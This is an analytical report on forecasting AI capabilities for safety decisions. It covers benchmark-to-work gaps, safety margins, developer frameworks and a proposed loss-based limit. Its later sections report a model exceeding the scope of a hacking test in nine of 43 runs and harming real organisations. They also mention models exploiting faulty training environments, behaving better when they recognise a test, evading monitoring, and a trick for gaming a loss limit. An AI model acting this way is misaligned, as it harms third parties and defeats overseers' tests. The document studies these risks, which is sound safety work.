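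One could object to converting the index into a time horizon, because the index summarises scores on dozens of benchmarks, METR's horizon comes from a single suite, and the conversion adds the errors of both. A forecaster can avoid the conversion by using a horizon that METR measured directly. The 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos preview was 3 hours 6 minutes in May, which is still about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, although this compares different companies' models. Errors in the human task times are also too small to explain the difference, since ErnestScribbler found that they could plausibly shift horizons by a factor of 2.3.

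Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, and this could matter more. If Moss is right, Naam's factor of 33 falls to about 3, unless the companies' figures need the same correction.

Some critics suggested that Anthropic is far ahead. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. An Anthropic lead could explain part of the factor of 133, which compares the best model from any company with OpenAI's agents, but it cannot explain the factor of 33, which does not mix companies in this way.

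Another reply is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work that is simply wrong, or to fix a fault in a system that the agent has no access to. Most benchmark tasks have a known solution. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. Refitting OpenAI's October rates with the impossible tasks removed shows how much this could explain:

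| Share of tasks that nobody could finish | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3 hours 31 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 30% | 5 hours 39 minutes | 1 hour 18 minutes |

Even in the last row, the 80% horizon grows by less than a factor of five. Impossible tasks could therefore be an important part of the explanation, but a full explanation would also require a poor conversion or a poor fit.

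People may also delegate harder work as agents improve. In October, a researcher may hand over a three-hour task that she would have kept for herself in March. If so, OpenAI's figures understate the progress. The growth of monitoring would make the figures overstate it, and outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger. OpenAI could find out by running its October agents on a sample of tasks from March.

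Naam is right that nobody should treat an extrapolated 80% horizon as the length of job that an AI system can do unchecked. His argument that progress is much slower than forecast is weaker, because it relies on the 80% level, where impossible tasks and the shape of the curve distort the estimate most. At the 50% level, the same company's data show growth at about the usual pace.

### Work that only a person can judge

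The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier, models were clearly below it. This can be consistent with the staff's verdict if a design can clear the bar without being useful to METR. But two ratings a year apart are too few to establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Forecasters therefore have far less to extrapolate from when predicting research judgment than when predicting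 coding scores.

In interviews, OpenAI's researchers described a similar weakness, criticising the agents' research judgment and complaining about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

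METR (2026) drew the same distinction when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. It found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because the model did well in a contest to train a small language model quickly. Though uncertain, METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

### From finished tasks to time saved

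An agent that finishes 46% of its tasks can be very useful or a waste of time, depending on how long it takes to brief the agent and check its work. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand. If briefing and checking take 20 minutes, and the researcher does the task herself whenever the agent fails, she spends an average of 20 + 0.54 × 180 = 117 minutes and saves about a third of her time. If briefing and checking take 90 minutes, the average is 187 minutes and she would have been faster without the agent. She breaks even when briefing and checking take 83 minutes. A benchmark score doesn't account for any of this, because checking the agent's work on a benchmark takes her no time.

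People are poor judges of whether AI saves them time. In 2025 METR ran a trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

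METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both uncertainty ranges included zero effect. Many participants had also held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which it helped most, so the real saving was probably larger. Holding back tasks in this way makes randomised trials harder to run as the tools get better. METR (2026) has also tried automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

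The first trial is a reason to be cautious about another of OpenAI's figures. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. That answer reflects how much researchers value the agents, which may differ a good deal from how much the agents speed up research.

Customers also don't benefit from faster coding until the rest of the work on a product is done. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. One possible reason is that coding is only part of the work. If the amount of code per release stayed the same and everything else took as long as before, a 180% increase in coding speed would raise releases by 30% when coding made up about 36% of the original work.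 Programmers may also have written more code for each release, or code that was worth less. In any of these cases, someone could have forecast the increase in coding activity correctly and still been badly wrong about the number of new products.

### The opposite error in mathematics

In mathematics, many forecasters overestimated the gap between test performance and real work. They expected models to do well on problems with known answers long before they could produce new results. The LEAP panel's forecasts for FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize Problems followed this pattern. This expectation was plausible because textbooks and papers contain the methods for solving known problems, whereas nobody has yet solved an open problem with those methods.

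By September 2026, models had nearly saturated FrontierMath, and that same month OpenAI published the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. On 6 October it released further results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely any efficient algorithm can approximate the best answer to a hard optimisation problem. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that models can only recombine what they have read.

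A famous open problem has much in common with a benchmark task. Mathematicians have already stated it precisely, the model needs no knowledge of a particular office or customer, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof. The forecasters focused on the one difference, that nobody had yet solved the problem, and overestimated how much it mattered.

The number of attempts matters too. A benchmark score is an average over attempts, but an open problem needs only one correct proof. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 5,000 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. A model that would score close to zero on a benchmark of such problems could still solve one if its developer can run enough attempts and recognise the right answer. In many jobs, however, every step must go right. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a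 20-step job only 36% of the time.

Checking is still a large part of the work, even in mathematics. OpenAI published formal versions of many of the October proofs. The day after the release, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others. Mathematicians could find that error by reading the argument. In a field where people discover mistakes only after months of use, it would be much harder to separate the correct results in a large batch from the incorrect ones.

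### Which way the error will run

These cases suggest some questions to ask before applying a predicted score to a particular kind of work:

- How quickly and reliably can someone tell a good result from a bad one? If checking takes nearly as long as doing the work, the score will overstate the benefit.
- Does one success make up for many failures, or does one failure spoil many successes? In the first case a low score can hide an important ability. In the second, even a score of 90% may be too low for unsupervised use.
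- Has somebody already written down the goal and everything needed to reach it? Agents do worse when they have to find out what the customer wants, or which research question is worth asking.
- Is the test closer to the model's training than the work is? A large gain on the test may then carry over only in part.
- What else has to happen before the result has an effect? Reviews, experiments and customers' decisions can all hold up work that an agent finished in an hour.

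In computer security, an average score is likely to understate what a model can do for an attacker looking for a way into any of a thousand companies, because the attacker needs only one success and knows at once whether an attempt has worked. The same score probably overstates how much of a defender's job the model can take over, because a defender has to protect every system without interrupting the business and may not notice a mistake for months.

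Where real tasks are available, a forecaster can measure the gap between a model's benchmark score and its success rate on those tasks. Suppose the current model scores 70% on a benchmark and completes 40% of a random sample of real tasks, a gap of 1.25 in log-odds. If the forecaster predicts that the next model will score 85% on the benchmark, subtracting the same gap gives about 62% on real tasks. The gap may change, so the forecaster should measure it again with each new model, using the same real tasks.

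## Using forecasts to decide on training and release

A developer has to decide whether to train a new model, whether to continue once training has begun, whether to let its own staff use the model, and whether to release it. The evidence improves at each step because there is more of the model to test, but less time remains to build any missing safeguards.

### Before training

Before training, the developer has no model to test but can forecast its pretraining loss, and perhaps some task scores, from small runs. The developer then has to add a rough allowance for the effect of post-training. The resulting forecast is often good enough to decide whether to start work on safeguards.

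Suppose that needing safeguards and not having them would cost a developer ten times as much as building them early. Building them early is then worthwhile if the chance of needing them is above one in ten. The invented forecast in the section on combining estimates gave 37% for the standard test and 58% for what a skilled team could get out of the model, so the developer should start building on either figure. Weighting the two trends differently moved the 37% to anywhere between 24% and 51%. That variation could change the decision only if lacking needed safeguards cost about two to four times as much as building them early. The calculation doesn't work for harms that nobody can reverse or put a price on, and a developer might reasonably act on a 1% chance of one of those.

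Regulators have mostly used training compute as their forecast. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described how laws on advanced AI largely assumed that larger pretraining runs were the way to more capable models. On that assumption, regulators can tell from the size of a planned run whether the model will need scrutiny. Caputo warned that companies were turning to other methods, such as reasoning at inference time.

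Efficiency has weakened the assumption further. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, many with far fewer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these included models that had advanced the frontier. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies above 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. The same number of operations produces a more capable model every year, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models.

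### The safety margin

During pretraining, the developer can compare the loss with the forecast curve and run the next capability test earlier if the loss is well below it. Reinforcement learning has no such dependable curve, so the developer has to test the model at intervals and decide in advance which score will require safeguards.

In the invented forecast, the developer was concerned about a score of 75% on a benchmark of hazardous skills. If it waits for a test to show 75%, a model may already have passed that level weeks earlier. The safety margin is the distance between the threshold and the score at which safeguards must be ready. In log-odds,

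trigger = threshold − growth before the next test − elicitation gap − test error

Suppose the developer tests every four months, and scores rise by between 1.2 and 2.4 log-odds a year. Better prompts, tools and budgets would add 0.5 to any score. A benchmark of about 45 tasks has a standard error of roughly 0.3 near the middle of the scale. Adding 1.645 times that, or 0.49, to the measured score leaves a 5% chance that the true score is higher.

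| | Slow trend | Fast trend |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (75%) | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Growth in four months | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Elicitation gap | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Test error | −0.49 | −0.49 |
| Trigger in log-odds | −0.29 | −0.69 |
| Trigger as a score | 43% | 33% |

The best model in the example scores 30%. It would take about five and a half months to reach the trigger on the slow trend, but only a little over three weeks on the fast one. If the safeguards take six months to build, the developer has to subtract another six months of growth from the trigger, so it should have started work at 29% on the slow trend or 13% on the fast one.

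More frequent tests make the choice of trend less important. With monthly tests, the triggers for the two trends are 50% and 48%. Keeping the four-month interval but using a benchmark of 200 tasks raises them to 49% and 39%. Frequent testing is therefore more useful when people disagree about the rate of progress, as they usually do. A fast trend at twice the rate of the slow one is realistic. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the capability index rises almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before.

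The main weakness of this calculation is that it assumes steady growth, whereas ability rises in steps, with each new model. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% before OpenAI announced o3's results in December 2024, and about 25% afterwards. That is a rise of 2.8 in log-odds, more than three times the allowance for four months on the fast trend. Regular tests of the old models would have given no warning of it. A developer also needs to test each new model before anyone uses it, and again during training whenever the developer changes the method.

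### Before internal use

A model can do harm before its developer releases it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risk that agents inside these companies would start running outside the companies' control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. If that is right, a test just before release comes too late to address the larger risk.

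Forecasts help here mainly by saving time. The developer can run a few quick tests on the finished model, predict its scores on the slower ones with a method such as BenchPress, and start with those whose predicted scores are closest to a trigger. The developer still needs time to run the slower tests properly, and METR's time-horizon measurement alone takes at least one to two weeks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses this speed limit on AI-driven research along with his other principles for legislation, which include risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research.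 Two weeks is barely enough for one standard measurement, and leaves no time for a second team to try to beat the first team's score.

The decision also affects later forecasts. If the new model speeds up research, progress will be faster than the trend the developer used to set its safety margin, starting the day staff begin using the model.

### Before release

A release decision depends on what other people can do with the model. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one way to measure this. Novices act out the main steps of an attack, such as one with a biological weapon, some with access to the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps. These trials are slow, so it is useful for a developer to forecast which models will need one.

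Tests can also miss rare dangerous answers because testers may try only a few thousand requests, while users will send millions. If 3,000 test requests produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1% (the upper end of a 95% interval, roughly 3/3,000). At that rate, ten million requests a day would produce about 10,000 dangerous answers a day.

Jones, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same requests by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure. For every request they estimate *p*, the probability that it makes the model produce the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is writing a particular text, they can multiply the probabilities that the model gives to the text's tokens, so they can detect a probability of one in a billion without making a billion attempts. The highest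 *p* in a sample rises predictably as the number of requests *n* grows. Their method implies that

−ln *p*_max(*n*) = *A* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *A* and *k* come from a fit to the most dangerous requests in the test. The formula has the same shape as the direct scaling law of Krajewski and colleagues, with requests in place of compute.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 requests has a *p* of one in a billion and the worst of 1,000 has a *p* of one in a million. −ln *p* falls from 20.7 to 13.8, a factor of two thirds. If every further tenfold increase has the same effect, the forecast is:

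| Requests | Highest probability of failure on a single request |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 0.0000001% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7% |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But a million requests would probably include one that produces the dangerous text about once in 60 attempts. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. The behaviours they forecast included giving instructions for dangerous chemicals and taking power-seeking actions.

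The forecast assumes that users' requests resemble the test requests, so an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works will succeed much sooner than the formula predicts. The method also requires the developer to name the unwanted behaviour in advance.

### What the frameworks require

The large developers have each published a framework that names dangerous capabilities in advance and links them to safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, sets out how a company can meet its duties under the AI Act. They differ in how much they ask for by way of forecasts:

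| Framework | Forecast | Safety margin | When to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | One threshold applies if the company observes or expects a doubled rate of progress | An early warning threshold for automated research | Risk reports in February and August 2026 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | None required | No stated size | Before major releases, with no fixed interval |
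| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Implied by the margin | Alert thresholds below each critical level | Often enough to keep the margin adequate |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Estimated dates for reaching the next risk tier | Required | At trigger points that the company sets |

The EU Code has the most explicit requirements. A company must estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing ones, and explain its assumptions and uncertainty. Its safety margin must allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the test, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The first two are close to terms in the formula above, and the third is a way to check them. But the Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so two companies could comply with very different margins.

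Google DeepMind's alert thresholds have the same purpose as the trigger in the invented example. The company sets them to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests, and it can test more often or lower the thresholds if progress speeds up.

Earlier frameworks measured the intervals between tests in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were additional compute. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's 2024 policy at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework at every sixfold increase. The last two also set maximum intervals in months of post-training. This was wise because OpenAI got from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss, so an interval based on pretraining alone might not have required any test between them.

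In 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the new threshold when it observes or expects progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. A forecast alone can therefore trigger the threshold.

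The threshold is still hard to apply. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic's acceleration is so uncertain that the true figure is about as likely to be above 2 as below it, and a company that waits until it is sure will act late. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

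### How forecasts of dangerous abilities have fared

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion, hacking, self-proliferation (acquiring resources and spreading copies of themselves) and reasoning about themselves. They found no strong dangerous abilities, and professional forecasters then predicted when later models would do well on the same tests. The median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability. For hacking, the earlier dates in that range have looked more accurate so far. The forecasts for the other abilities are harder to score, because a fair check would require running current models on the original tests with the original pass marks.

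Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the clearest case of an AI system gaining the ability to hack. Anthropic reports that the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. The difficulty for defenders moved from finding flaws to patching them fast enough.

Public forecasts had covered some of the abilities behind this. Extending the longest time horizon from November 2025 with a doubling time of four months gives about 11 hours for April 2026. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, which is above the trend but within the usual error. On the security exercises in Cybench, Claude Opus 4.5 had already exceeded both the trend and the survey forecasts by at least 16 points in November. Comparing that result with the forecasts would have given several months' warning that hacking ability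 was improving faster than expected.

However, neither a time horizon nor a Cybench score indicates how many unknown flaws a model will find in real software. That number depends on how often people run the model as well as on its ability. If the chance of finding a serious flaw rises from 0.1% to 5% per attempt, 200,000 attempts yield 10,000 flaws instead of 200, yet both rates would be low scores on a benchmark. To predict this effect, a forecaster would have needed a trend in the success rate on real software and an estimate of how many attempts people would pay for.

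METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a safety argument can depend on such forecasts. Anthropic had rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

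The review was fairly light. It drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. The review's conclusion also holds only while the models stay weak enough. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and the previous one dated from 24 February, nearly five months earlier. On the fast trend in the invented example, a 30% score would rise to about 52% in that time. The company therefore needs a forecast to set the date by which it must replace an argument from limited ability.

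### A common limit based on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve in November to support his proposal that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that none will cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of reasoning, would define "well enough". The industry would then agree on the next limit. "We must establish a stopping point," he said in an interview quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

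A limit on loss has an advantage because a developer with a settled training recipe can forecast loss before the large run begins. If the forecast crosses the limit, the developer can make the run smaller. With a limit on task scores, the developer often can't tell whether a model will cross it until after training.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out his three objections. The first is that loss doesn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's index.

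He also thinks companies could easily get around a limit by changing the training to worsen the loss without making the model less capable. For example, a model that gives the right token a 90% probability has a loss of 0.11 on it. If the developer makes all the model's predictions less confident, so that the right token gets 60%, the loss rises to 0.51, but the model still ranks that token first. An auditor could undo this trick by adjusting the confidence back. Larsen and colleagues mention the cruder trick of building a model that never outputs the letter Z, so that its perplexity is infinite on any text containing one. They expect auditors to catch blatant cases, but think it could be unclear whether a new tokenizer or training objective counts as cheating.

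Kaplan's most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. A model rewarded for exploiting a fault in its training environment can learn to exploit faults elsewhere.

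A limit on loss would also leave companies free to keep looking for better training methods. Larsen and colleagues worry that these discoveries would accumulate unused until someone leaked or stole them, or until the limit ended. If research continued at its recent pace during a year-long limit, the first training run afterwards could recover most of the delayed progress. They still think the proposal would do more good than harm if a third party enforced it, because it would gain time and other rules could follow. Pachocki's essay does not say who would enforce it.

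Besides loss, Kaplan would track overall capability after all training, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with Amodei's waiting period and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. His measures cover more of the risk, but they are harder to forecast. Nobody has a scaling law for how well models evade monitoring, and METR's estimate of the research speed-up took eleven weeks and still ranged from 1.3 to 3. A sensible compromise would be to use the loss forecast to decide whether a run may start, and the broader measures to decide whether anyone may use the model.

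Other critics object to capability limits in general. In a comment under the post by Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argued for caps on compute or for delays before deployment. He also doubted that anyone can get strong evidence that resuming is safe. Under any limit tied to a milestone, companies will either wait indefinitely or settle for weak evidence if nobody can tell whether the milestone has been reached.

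### What a forecast of ability leaves out

All of these methods predict how often a model will succeed at an assigned task. They can't predict which goals it will pursue when it has no assigned task, or what else it will do while working on one.

AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access left on and the usual cyber safeguards switched off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Even a perfect forecast of how often Mythos 5 would retrieve the data would not have predicted those actions.

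Testers can count unsanctioned actions as well as successes. Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% range of about 11% to 35%. But that figure applies only to this setting, and conduct is harder to extrapolate than ability. When AISI repeated the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, its conduct in tests is a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere. Developers also train directly on conduct, and Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has only taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks.

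The other omission is abilities that nobody tests. One limitation listed in Anthropic's risk report is that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale. A forecaster can at least look at how often earlier models surprised their testers. If three of the last ten major models had shown a dangerous ability that nobody had tested for, the next one might have about a 30% chance of doing the same. That would be a reason to restrict the use of new models for a while, even though it doesn't indicate which abilities to look for.

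### The case for forecasts and the case for precaution

The best argument for relying on forecasts is that the alternatives also depend on predictions. Safeguards take months to build, so a company that acts only on tests of its present model is assuming that the next one will be about as capable. For benchmark scores since 2022, that assumption has been less accurate than almost any trend line. A company can also check a written forecast against the results and, if it has repeatedly guessed too low, widen its safety margin.

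Even people who want to stop AI development depend on forecasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and seeking an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and his urgency comes largely from his group's predictions. Forecasts can also help check whether a precaution achieves much. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, and the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

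The case for precaution is that forecasts are least reliable when they matter most. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk of losing control even for the next few months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve AI research will cause a sudden jump in ability. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. If the fast trend in the invented example doubled again, the trigger would fall from 33% to 18%. The current model, at 30%, would already be far past it, so the margin would have failed even with no error in the tests.

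Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. Better forecasts of benchmark scores won't settle the disagreement over a pause, which is mostly about politics and how hard alignment is. Cotra's proposal is useful whichever side is right. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the risk themselves. Current practice is far from that, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show.

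Past errors suggest that a company that continues to train models has good reason to start on safeguards early when a forecast is high, since it would waste some work if the forecast were wrong. But a low forecast is a poor reason to skip a test or put off a safeguard, because even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had assigned almost no probability to the speed-up that the group inferred in November.
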